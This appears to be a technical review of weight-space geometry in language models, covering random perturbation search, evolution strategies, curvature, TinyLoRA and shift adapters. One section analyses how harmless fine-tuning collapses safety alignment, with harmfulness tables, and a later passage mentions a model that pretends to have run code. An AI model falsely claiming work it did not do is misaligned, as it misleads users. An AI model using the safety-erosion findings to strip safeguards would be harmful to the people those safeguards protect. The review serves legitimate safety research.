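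Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, guarded against this in their search, which covered 18 models. For each model and noise level, they made 300 noisy copies, scored them on 32 questions, and retested the best 20 on 64 new questions. They called a copy an expert only if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least ten points on the new questions.

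On GSM8K, they found experts in 12 of the 18 models. Only the best 20 of 300 copies were retested, and on average 20% of those passed, which is about four copies in 300. The share of retested copies that passed ranged from 87% for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B to 3% or less for ten of the models. With only 64 questions, a copy can occasionally pass a ten-point threshold by luck, so the lowest figures may be due to chance.

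Luck cannot explain the 87% figure, though, so some of those copies really were better at the test. They may not have been better at maths, because Gan and Isola traced most of the gain for the same model, Qwen2.5-3B, to formatting.

Experts were much rarer for the nine other behaviours that Gröger and colleagues tried, such as answering in French, talking like a pirate or copying the input. The average share of experts was 1.3%, and they found experts for only 12 of the 162 pairs of model and behaviour. No model had experts for French, the pirate or a "grumpy critic". Experts were more likely when a constant shift of the model's internal state could produce the behaviour over a wide range of sizes and directions. This makes sense if random noise has to land in that range by chance.

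Lžičař concludes in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* that good copies aren't necessarily easy to find, even where they are common. The paper compared a search over random perturbations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with low-rank searches, which are confined to a few directions, and gave each the same number of trials. In a Countdown test divided into four windows, the fixed low-rank searches won two and lost two. Results improved when the selection could use the test answers, but this is impossible in practice and also rewards luck.

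### How evolution strategies combine perturbations

RandOpt keeps the good copies and throws the rest away, whereas evolution strategies use them all. In the version by Qiu and colleagues, each training step makes 30 noisy copies of the current model, scores them, and moves the model by a weighted average of their noise:

θ_new = θ + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here N is the number of copies, α sets the size of the step, and εᵢ is the noise of copy i before scaling by σ. Zᵢ is the copy's score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If three copies score 60%, 64% and 68%, their Z values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The model moves towards the noise of the best copy and away from that of the worst, so a bad copy is as informative as a good one. The next step starts from the model's new weights with fresh noise.

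Evolution strategies with 30 copies of the model per step raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 31.2% to 66.8% on Countdown, compared with 55.1% for PPO and 54.2% for GRPO. Earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more copies per step, so 30 had seemed far too few for billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for evolution strategies on all seven of their models, but tuned the reinforcement learning methods separately for each.

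Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that this can work even when none of the 30 copies are better than the current model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 500 steps on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles, and at each step compared the copies with the current model on the same 800 problems. At first a good share of the copies did better. Partway through training that share fell to about zero, but the model kept improving. The same thing happened with a 60,000-weight image network trained from scratch, so the effect isn't limited to language models.

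This is partly because the formula doesn't include the current model's score. In the example above, the update would have been the same even if the current model had scored 70%, better than all three copies.

The update also moves the model much less than the noise in each copy does. Dailey and colleagues used σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005, so each copy is 84 away from the current model, but the update is only about 7.6 long because the noise of the 30 copies mostly cancels. Damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the update causes about 1/120 as much of it as the noise in a typical copy.

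The useful part of the movement does not cancel in the same way. Each copy moves about 0.001 along the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, but it is as likely to move downhill as uphill. In the ideal case, the update reliably moves uphill, by 0.0005 on average. That is half as far as a copy typically moves along the gradient, with less than 1% of the harm.

Two further experiments support this account. With noise of 0.0001 or 0.00025, some copies beat the current model, but training made much less progress because small, jagged variations in the score masked the differences between directions. In the other experiment, Dailey and colleagues updated the model using only the best of the 30 copies, with the step scaled down to the length of a normal update. The model improved, but less than with the weighted average.

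This also helps explain why the averaged weights in the OLMo table had so little effect. Averaging 50 copies once is a single short step, while evolution strategies take hundreds of such steps, each from a new starting point.

### Flat on average, sloped for each task

These results are compatible with flat basins. When the noise is small, with standard deviation σ, curvature lowers the copies' average score by about σ²/2 times the sum of the downward curvatures in all directions. The gradient makes their scores vary, with a standard deviation of about σ times its length. A flat basin only requires the drop in the average to be small. If a model could still improve at some task, its score on that task has a nonzero gradient, and roughly half of all small random steps raise the score.

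Gan and Isola similarly argue that the pre-training loss can be flat where the scores on individual tasks are not, because the loss adds up many tasks. RandOpt's noise, at 0.001 to 0.003, also stays within the basin that Chen and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-7B.

Dailey and colleagues observed both effects. Around the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average score stayed roughly constant as the noise grew, while the spread of scores grew almost in proportion to the noise. After 100 steps of training on the task, the same noise consistently lowered the score. Solution density is therefore high when the basin is wide and the model can still improve on the task, and it falls as training leaves less room for improvement.

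In large models, nearby weights that do slightly better on a given task are probably common, because performance slopes upward in some directions from the current weights. Copies that do much better are rarer, and some of them score higher only because they use the right format or have a convenient habit. RandOpt's large gains seem to come mostly from voting among the copies, though selecting the better copies seems to help weaker models.

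Evolution strategies improve a single set of weights, but for every unit an update moves in the direction that improves task performance, it moves about 15,000 units in directions that do nothing for the task. Over 500 steps, this drift adds up to a distance of about 171, which is twice as far as any single noisy copy and still inside the basin radius of 251. A model can only keep working after that much drift if nearly all directions around it are flat.

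## Why do a few directions in weight space change behaviour far more than the rest?

Evolution strategies can move a 7-billion-weight model a distance of 171 in weight space without breaking it, while adversarial fine-tuning can do serious damage within a distance of 0.1. Both are possible because curvature varies enormously between directions, so the effect of a step depends on its direction.

### The cost of a step

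A small weight change δ produces a KL divergence of about ½ δᵀFδ and changes the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix and H is the Hessian of the loss. Neither formula has a linear term. KL divergence has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0, so its slope there is zero. The loss formula assumes that training has brought the loss gradient to zero.

For a model with d weights, either matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors, each with its own curvature λ. If the step moves by a₁ along the first eigenvector, a₂ along the second and so on, the costs simply add up:

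cost ≈ ½ (λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + … + λ_d a_d²)

In a step of length r, the squares a₁², a₂² and so on add up to r². A step along the sharpest direction produces a change of r²λ_max/2. In a random step of the same length, each square averages r²/d, so the average change is r²/(2d) times the trace of the matrix, which is the sum of all the curvatures.

Suppose a model has a million weights, with ten directions of curvature 100 and 999,990 of curvature 0.001. The sharp directions and the flat ones each contribute about 1,000 to the trace, so the average curvature is about 0.002. A step of length 0.1 along a sharp direction raises the loss by 0.5. A random step of the same length raises it by 0.00001 on average, which is 50,000 times less. A random step would need a length of about 22 to raise the loss by 0.5 on average.

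Random sampling would reveal little about the ten sharp directions, because fewer than one random step in a thousand does more than twice the average damage. A model can therefore have both the wide basin that Chen and colleagues found in random directions and the cliff they found along the worst one.

### Where sharp directions come from

The Fisher information along a direction v is the average of (g·v)², where g is the gradient of the log-probability of an answer sampled from the model. A direction is sharp if the gradients for many different texts have a sizeable component along it.

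Even weak agreement between gradients can make one direction much sharper than the rest. Suppose that in a model with a million weights, every gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.3 or −0.3 with one shared direction. The curvature along that direction is 0.09. If the remaining 0.91 is spread evenly over the other 999,999 directions, each gets less than a millionth, and the shared direction is about 100,000 times as sharp as any of them.

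*Hessian Surgery* (2026) measured a similar gap in a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ten classes. Eight eigenvalues of its Hessian, ranging from 20.5 to 828.6, were far larger than the rest, whose median was 0.0134. The largest was about 62,000 times that median. Theory predicts about one fewer sharp direction than there are classes, because these directions correspond to contrasts between classes.

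Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, gives a more general explanation. Small changes to a network's architecture, data or way of measuring distance can turn it into a highly symmetric reference case, where symmetry forces many directions to have exactly the same curvature, often zero. The real network is slightly less symmetric, so these equal curvatures spread out into a large cluster near zero and a few outliers. Arjevani analyses three-layer networks in most detail and also applies the idea to transformers.

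### Measured curvature in language models

Granziol and Juarev used the Lanczos method to estimate the Hessian's spectrum, the distribution of its eigenvalues. The method repeatedly multiplies a random starting direction by the Hessian and builds a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the Hessian's most extreme ones. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, they found outlier eigenvalues isolated from the rest. Using 30 times as much text hardly changed the result, and the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia also gave a consistent spectrum.

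The outliers appeared only with step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.001, where the step size is how far the method moves the weights to compare gradients. At 0.00001 or 0.01, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, so a measurement that shows no sharp directions may have used the wrong step size.

OpenAI's 120-billion-weight open model had large negative eigenvalues on Wikipedia text. The loss curves downward along the corresponding directions, so the model isn't at a minimum for that text, and the quadratic formula for the loss omits a slope term. The quadratic formula for KL divergence is unaffected. Granziol and Juarev ran only ten Lanczos steps on this model and call the resulting plot indicative.

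In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) propose that the number of sharp directions doesn't grow in proportion to a model's size. They made 240 noisy copies of each of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and scored them on 320 questions from each of three benchmarks. The expected gain from picking the best of N copies levelled off at around 30 to 40 copies at every model size.

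This is weak support for the hypothesis, because the gain would level off however many sharp directions there were. The best of 30 draws from any bell curve lies about 2.0 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 60 only about 2.3. Liang and colleagues also measured each copy's gain on the same questions they used to pick it, so the measured gain includes luck.

More direct evidence comes from estimating the curvature of the GSM8K score after averaging it over small random weight perturbations. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the curvature, fell as the models grew.

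These results also allow a rough check of the quadratic rule. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 lowered the 7-billion-weight model's GSM8K accuracy by about 1.1 points on average, and noise of 0.003 lowered it by 6.3 points. The rule predicts that tripling the noise makes the drop nine times as large, but the measured drop was about six times as large. With noise of 0.01, accuracy fell from 94% to zero.

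Uneven curvature may also explain why a model's score often rises, peaks and then falls when training continues at fixed settings, as Liang and colleagues saw with both evolution strategies and GRPO. In their simplified model, training quickly corrects errors along sharply curved directions, which produces the early gains. Meanwhile, random noise from the updates builds up along flatter directions, where the pull back towards the best weights is weak, and eventually lowers the score more than further corrections raise it.

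A simulation with 16 directions of curvature 1 and 112 of curvature 0.05 reproduced the rise and fall. In real training on Countdown, larger populations, which average out more of the noise, delayed and softened the decline. Dailey and colleagues also point to measurements in which total drift under evolution strategies matched a random walk's to within a few per cent.

### Can harmless training curve towards harm?

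Harmless fine-tuning weakens safeguards, as Bach and colleagues found with the Dolly examples. This would be unexpected if safety depends on a few sharp directions and fine-tuning changes the weights at random. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that, in a model with d weights, about k/d of a random update's squared length falls along k sensitive directions. For 100 sensitive directions in a 7-billion-weight model, that is one part in 70 million.

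Springer and colleagues propose that training starts perpendicular to the sensitive directions and then curves towards them. Suppose a model has one harmless weight x and one safety-sensitive weight y, both starting at 0, and fine-tuning minimises −x − cxy. At first the slope along y is zero, so only x moves, reaching about t after training time t. As x grows, the slope along y becomes −cx, so y moves too and reaches about ct²/2.

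If moving a distance y reduces safety by ½λy², and y = ½ct² after training time t, the damage is λc²t⁴/8. With λ = 100 and c = 0.1, the damage is 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

The general case works the same way. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H is that loss's Hessian, training by very small gradient steps moves the weights by

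θ(t) − θ(0) = −tg + ½t²Hg + smaller terms

The first term can miss the sensitive directions while the second points into them. Springer and colleagues state three conditions for this to happen:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity:** the Fisher matrix computed on safety-related text has k directions with curvature of at least λ, and the curvatures of all the others add up to almost nothing.
2. **Initial orthogonality:** g has almost no component along those k directions.
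3. **Curvature coupling:** Hg does have a component along them, and its length, weighted by the Fisher matrix, is at least γ.

They measure safety damage as the KL divergence from the original model on safety-related text, assuming that the original model already gives ideal answers there. Under the three conditions, the Fisher-weighted distance moved along the sensitive directions grows like γt²/2. The damage is half the square of that distance, or about γ²t⁴/8. (Their summary of the law includes an extra factor of λ, but γ already takes the curvature into account.)

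The law could explain why safety seems unaffected early in training and then fails quickly. Springer and colleagues call the damage structurally inevitable, but this follows only if all three conditions hold, and only early in training. Even the million-weight example above would fail the first condition, because its flat directions have as much total curvature as its ten sharp ones.

The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error term that can grow like t³, which is much larger than t⁴ when t is small. The lower bound can then be negative, which makes it uninformative.

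The gap partly closes if the initial direction has exactly zero Fisher information on safety text. The quadratic term of the KL divergence along the path is then zero, and the cubic term must be zero too, because otherwise the divergence would be negative on one side of the starting point. The damage therefore starts at t⁴ or later, though its size depends on more than γ. If the initial overlap is small but not zero, a small t² term comes first.

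When the sensitive directions rotate during training, the correction for this rotation also grows like t², so the coupling has to be strong enough to outweigh it.

### Do real models meet the conditions?

Springer and colleagues tested the first condition by computing gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. They treated each weight matrix separately and used random projection to compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers. A few eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix were much larger than the others.

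100 gradients can span at most 100 directions, so at least 3,996 of the 4,096 eigenvalues had to be zero. The steep decline among the first 100 is evidence of uneven curvature, but such a small sample cannot establish that the curvature in all the other directions adds up to almost nothing.

Treating matrices separately may also miss sensitive directions that span several layers. Granziol and Juarev tested how well the Hessian can be approximated by ignoring interactions between layers. The average error was 94% of the true value for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights and 121% for a coding model with 1.3 billion. For the coding model, the approximate result also pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the true one. The approximation may work better for the Fisher matrix.

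Springer and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on seven datasets, each with 100 examples except SamSum. Another language model rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
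| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

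Fine-tuning on a hundred maths problems made Qwen3 much more harmful but barely affected LLaMA. Fine-tuning LLaMA with LoRA on either maths or summaries didn't make it any more harmful, so fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always damage safety.

An overlap score, δᵀFδ, was computed for each fine-tuned model from the compressed update and Fisher matrix. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones, but it missed the specially chosen Alpaca examples. With LoRA, it didn't clearly track harmfulness. The score is presented as a way to assess risk in advance, but it can only be computed after fine-tuning because it requires the finished update.

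The overlap score also doesn't show whether the path bent, because an update that pointed into the sensitive directions from the start would score highly too. Springer and colleagues didn't measure the second or third condition, or track how the damage grew over time.

They say the necessary curvature calculation takes too much computation. However, Hg is a single product of the Hessian and a vector, and Granziol and Juarev compute such products for far larger models with about as much computation as two gradients. Calculating its Fisher-weighted length then requires only the dot products of Hg with a sample of safety gradients, so testing the third condition looks feasible.

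Other work gives the theory mixed support. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that safety training makes the Fisher landscape for safety flatter than in the baseline model. Harmless fine-tuning then concentrates sharpness again in the later layers, where it disrupts the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. The flattening fits poorly with the idea that safety training leaves behind unusually sharp directions, although a flatter landscape can still be much sharper in some directions than in others. The results do support the claim that curvature changes during fine-tuning.

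*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* studied Pythia-70M as it was fine-tuned and then trained again on its pre-training data. The narrower the distribution of the fine-tuning data, the more the second-order (curvature) term contributed to changes in the fine-tuning loss. So curvature matters in real training, but this experiment didn't test whether it steers harmless updates towards unsafe behaviour.

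*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on how closely the fine-tuning data resemble the model's possible aligned and non-aligned answers. It criticises accounts based on safety-related gradient directions as static. This criticism applies less to Springer and colleagues, whose theory describes how the path changes.

### Does safety have directions of its own?

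Several defences assume that safety has its own directions in weight space, which fine-tuning could avoid. One is AsFT, by Yang and colleagues, which keeps updates close to the alignment direction. Their model tolerated much longer steps along this direction than along harmful ones.

AsFT penalises the part of the update perpendicular to the alignment direction by adding its squared length to the training loss. Yang and colleagues tested it with between 0% and 20% harmful examples in the training data. On average, unsafe answers fell from 21.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 4.1%, while accuracy on the intended task stayed at about 83%. With Safe LoRA, which projects the update towards the alignment direction after training, 6.8% of answers were unsafe and accuracy fell to 81.0%.

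They also argue that the alignment direction must contain safety information because harmful updates were closer to perpendicular to it than random directions, whose average cosine with it was 0.0085. But with 7 billion weights, random directions should have an average cosine of about 0.000012. The comparison probably used much smaller pieces of the model or a different calculation, so the gap is hard to interpret.

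Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether such directions are specific to safety. For five Llama and Qwen models, they took the update from base model to aligned model and used singular value decomposition to find its leading directions in each weight matrix. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each new update that lay along those directions.

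Neither kind of update had a larger component along the leading alignment directions than along random ones. But the component along the alignment directions improved maths and increased harmfulness more than an equally large component along random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly influence behaviour in general and are not specific to safety.

The differences between the leading alignment directions and random directions are fairly small. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers. Keeping the leading half of the alignment directions gave 55% on GSM8K and a harmfulness score of 1.80 out of 5, compared with 52% and 1.68 for random directions.

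For Qwen2.5-7B, the same comparison gave 75% on GSM8K with both the alignment directions and random ones, but harmfulness was 1.60 with the alignment directions and 1.48 with the random ones. The difference in harmfulness could be noise, or the larger model's alignment directions could matter somewhat more for safety than for maths.

Removing the alignment directions from mixed updates reduced both harmfulness and maths ability. It reduced maths ability more than removing random directions did, and gave no clear extra protection. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the leading directions of the different updates. In the aligned models, those of the harmful and maths updates overlapped with each other more than either did with those of the alignment update. That may be partly because the harmful and maths updates both started from the same aligned model, while the alignment update started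 from the base model.

Yang and colleagues mainly measured how far a model can move along particular directions before its safety fails, while Ponkshe and colleagues mainly measured whether the influential directions affect safety alone. Both findings can be true, because a small movement along a direction can break a model's safety even if that direction also affects its maths ability.

Ponkshe and colleagues expect a defence that uses these directions to cause a proportional loss of ability, but AsFT caused almost none. One likely reason is that AsFT applies its penalty during training, so the model can find another way to learn the task, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues cut pieces out of finished updates. Replacing the alignment direction with a random one, while keeping the same penalty, would show whether AsFT works mainly by keeping updates small.

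If safety and general ability do share sharp directions, harmless fine-tuning may damage safety without the training path bending towards those directions. If a maths gradient overlaps with the safety-sensitive directions from the start, it moves the weights along them in proportion to training time t, so the damage grows like t². Ponkshe and colleagues compared finished updates, so the overlap they found could have been there from the start or developed later. Measuring the KL divergence on harmful requests during the first steps of training would help distinguish these cases. Doubling the training time should multiply the divergence by about 4 if the overlap was there from the start, and by about 16 if curvature created it.

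## How small an update is enough to produce a chosen behaviour?

If a model's behaviour depends mostly on a few directions in weight space, fine-tuning might need only a few adjustable numbers. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how few. They chose a random subspace of weight space and trained a model only inside it:

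θ = θ₀ + Pv

Here v is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that turns them into a change to all the weights. The task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of full fine-tuning's score. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, for example, the target is 76.5%.

RoBERTa-Large, a text model with about 355 million weights, had an intrinsic dimension of 207 on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The target is lenient, because about two-thirds of the pairs do mean the same thing, so a model that always answered "yes" would be right that often. Still, the older and smaller BERT-Base had an intrinsic dimension of 1,608 on the same test. Intrinsic dimension also fell steadily as Aghajanyan and colleagues pre-trained a RoBERTa model from scratch.

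A random subspace can contain a good model only if good models are very common. In three dimensions, a random line through a point will almost certainly miss a given line but cross a given plane. Similarly, a random 207-dimensional subspace should meet the set of good weights if about 207 directions matter and the weights can vary freely along the others.

An update with few trainable numbers can still move the weights a long way. Only about 1/1,300 of the gradient's length lies in a random subspace of this size, so the weights have to move about 1,300 times as far as they would along the full gradient to get the same initial improvement. The method depends on most of that movement being harmless.

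### From LoRA to 13 parameters

LoRA applies the same idea to each weight matrix separately. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 update has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. LoRA needs more parameters than a random subspace because it learns which directions to use, while a random subspace fixes them in advance. Even a rank-1 LoRA for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million parameters. Researchers also use LoRA to measure intrinsic dimension. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares ways of writing out a solution by training LoRAs of 20 or 30 different sizes on Gemma-3 models.

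Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much smaller with a method called TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of the original matrix W and contain its strongest directions, usually two. Each P is a fixed random matrix, here 2 by 2. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 13 such numbers, taking up 26 bytes, control changes to 196 matrices.

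Training the 13 parameters with GRPO on GSM8K raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%. The next table shows the results of a second experiment, in which Morris and colleagues trained on harder maths problems.

| Parameters trained in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
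| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Before training, the model scores 76% on GSM8K in the first experiment and 88.2% in the second, so the gain from training 13 parameters is either 15 points or less than 4. The model and the test are the same, so the difference must come from the prompt, the sampling or the marking. Much of the larger gain may therefore come from better formatting, which Gan and Isola found accounts for most of RandOpt's gain on this test. The ten-point rise on MATH-500 is more impressive. Across the six tests, training 13 parameters gave on average about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

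The 13 parameters cannot have memorised the training problems. They hold 208 bits in total, so training chooses among at most 2²⁰⁸ possible models. A standard bound for a finite set of models then gives 95% confidence that accuracy on new problems of the same kind is at most ten percentage points below accuracy on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive more refined bounds of this type.

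Reinforcement learning with GRPO reached 91% with 13 parameters and 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example solutions, reached only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because a reward carries at most one bit of information, all of it about whether the answer was right. An example solution contains far more information, most of it about wording, and a tiny update can't store it all.

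In this comparison, GRPO trained the model on its own answers, while supervised fine-tuning used someone else's solutions. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers would help separate the effect of the training method from the effect of where the solutions came from.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, found that Bayesian optimisation can replace GRPO. This method fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next ones. With one to four TinyLoRA parameters, it matched or beat GRPO across ten models. When they scored each model's single most likely answer, Bayesian optimisation needed about 2,000 generated answers on average to overtake the final result that GRPO reached with 101,000. The advantage over supervised fine-tuning seems to come from scoring the final answer, regardless of how the parameters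 are then adjusted.

Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only has to learn a different style, such as writing longer solutions. Consistent with this, Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems. With fewer than five trained parameters, Llama barely improved. All of these experiments were on maths, so they don't show that 13 parameters would be enough for other skills.

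### The part of an update that is the same for every input

If fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model can already do, its effect inside the model might be similar for every input. Gröger and colleagues tested this on 26 benchmarks, using the 18 models they had searched for experts. Seventeen were tasks with labelled answers, such as science questions and sorting articles by topic. The other nine were the behaviours from that search, such as returning the last word of the input.

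They looked at what a LoRA update ΔW adds to the model's calculations. If z is a hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text at some point inside the model, the update adds ΔWz. With μ as the average hidden state over many inputs, this splits into two parts:

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The first part is the same for every input, and the second varies between inputs and averages to zero. Gröger and colleagues ran the models with only one part at a time. The shared part alone kept 85% of LoRA's gain on the 17 tasks. Removing the shared part left 61% of the gain, and two other ways of removing it left 84% and 75%. So the shared part is enough for most of the gain, but the models can often do well without it.

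LoRA moved the hidden states for different inputs in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.91 to the shared direction. This is weaker evidence that training created a shared direction than it seems, because an untrained LoRA with random weights scored 0.84 on the same measure. Hidden states at the end of a prompt probably have so much in common that almost any update would push them in similar directions.

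A more direct test was to train only a constant shift in the model's hidden state. The shift adapter adds one learned vector per layer, the same for every input and every position in the text, and leaves all the original weights unchanged. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adapter has 43,008 parameters, compared with 9.2 million for a rank-8 LoRA. Average accuracy across 18 models and 17 tasks was 0.746 with the shift adapter, 0.745 with LoRA and 0.620 with neither.

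The two methods also fixed mostly the same mistakes. Each method typically got right 82% of the questions that the other newly answered correctly, compared with 51% expected by chance. Full fine-tuning reached only 0.718, so the training recipe may not have suited larger updates.

The largest gain was on DBpedia, a task of sorting articles by topic, where accuracy rose from 51% to 98.5%. On medical exam questions, accuracy rose only from 50.8% to 54.3%. We would expect this if the adapters mainly taught the models how to answer and gave them few new facts.

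A constant push can make a model return the last word of any input, even though that word is different each time, because the later layers process the push together with the hidden state for the particular input. Suppose a unit in a later layer passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Adding 3 to an input of 2 raises the output from 2 to 5, but adding 3 to an input of −5 gives −2, so the output stays at zero.

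Adding a small vector b to a model's activations changes the output of the later layers by about J(x)b, where J(x) is a matrix of derivatives that depends on the input x. The same b can therefore have different effects on different inputs, so it could switch on copying while the original model finds the word to copy.

### Bringing out an ability or storing something new

Two of the nine behaviours followed arbitrary rules that the models could learn only from the training examples. One was a cipher that replaced the input's first letter according to a fixed scheme. The other was a lookup table that assigned an unrelated word to each of the 26 possible first letters. LoRA's shared part kept the least of its gain on these two, 74% on average (84% for the cipher and 64% for the table), compared with 92% on rules the models could already follow, such as copying the input.

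Gröger and colleagues treat this as the limit of their account because the model has to store something new here. But 74% is still most of the gain, and a shift adapter trained directly on larger tables could recall about 200 entries. A constant shift can evidently store new information too, so its success does not prove that the model already had the ability.

A better test is whether the adapter works on cases that were not in its training data. Gröger and colleagues trained shift adapters on only eight examples. On the lookup table, the adapters answered 28% of prompts correctly when the first letter had appeared in training and 0.1% when it hadn't. On new inputs, eight examples gave 59% of the gain from 80 examples for behaviours such as answering in French, and 68% for rules such as copying. Eight examples could hardly teach a model French, so the adapter must be using what the model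 already knew.

To try to predict what a shift adapter could learn, they also trained a simple linear classifier to identify the correct answer from the original model's hidden states, using six rules and four models. The shift adapters learned only rules that the classifier could recover. They reached at least 93% accuracy on a rule that assigned arbitrary answers to the number of words in a list. When the answer depended on the number of vowels, both the adapters and the classifier stayed near the chance level of 33%, while a rank-64 LoRA reached 52% and 55% on two of the models.

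A constant push can apparently attach a new answer to something the model already computes, such as the first letter or the number of words, but it can't make the model compute something new. Dividing abilities into old and new would describe this limit less exactly, because the lookup table from letters to answers is new even though the model already represents the letters.

The failure of a shift adapter's constant push also doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability. Gröger and colleagues tested OLMo-2-7B on answering in 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens of pre-training, the model answered in 40 to 42 of them with LoRA, but in only 7 or 8 with the shift adapter. After 105 billion tokens, it answered in 38 to 41 with the shift adapter. They conclude that the ability formed between these two points.

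But LoRA had only 160 training examples for each writing system, too few to teach a language. Perhaps the early model had already learned something of these languages in a form that a constant push could not bring out. The score measured only whether the output was in the right script, so LoRA may also have taught the model to produce, say, Thai letters without meaningful Thai.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found another way to test the difference between eliciting an ability and teaching one, which Donoway and colleagues (2025) had formalised. They trained a random few per cent of a LoRA's parameters on examples of a behaviour and compared the result with training all of them.

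One experiment used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes pretends to have run code. An earlier search over many prompts had found some that triggered this behaviour, but none that made the model lash out angrily or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the full effect for pretending to run code and none of it for the other two behaviours. This difference may be due to the other two being absent from the original model, but safety training may also have made them harder to produce.

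Gemma3-27b-it tends to express distress in long conversations. In one test, training 5% of its parameters was enough to bring out this tendency about as strongly as training all of them. It took at least 25% to make the model answer in Greek or mention birds in almost every sentence. Gemma can surely write Greek, so the size of the update needed seems to depend on what a model is inclined to do as well as on what it can do.

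These experiments suggest that eliciting a behaviour and storing one differ in degree. Small updates work best when the model already does most of the computation and sometimes behaves in the desired way, but no parameter count cleanly separates the two.

### Is a behaviour one fixed direction?

Gröger and colleagues' measurements show that constant pushes in different directions can produce the same behaviour. Rotating a trained push by 34 degrees in a random direction kept 90% of the gain for the typical behaviour, and rotating it by 50 degrees kept half. Separate training runs for the same behaviour could also produce pushes in quite different directions, with a cosine of only 0.13 in one model. Putting examples in the prompt moved the hidden states in another direction, almost perpendicular to the trained push.

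The useful directions in weight space also change as the model trains. In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) trained a small transformer with about 500,000 weights to copy, reverse, sort and add digits. They then trained it on one task until it got much worse at another, and retrained it on the original mixture of tasks to recover the lost skill.

At any one point, the gradients for a task lay mostly in a subspace of two to eight dimensions. Over 100 recovery steps, the overlap between this subspace and the starting one fell from 1.0 to between 0.12 and 0.17, which is still far above the overlap of two random subspaces. Ordinary training recovered 30% accuracy on the lost task, while training confined to the starting subspace recovered only 10%.

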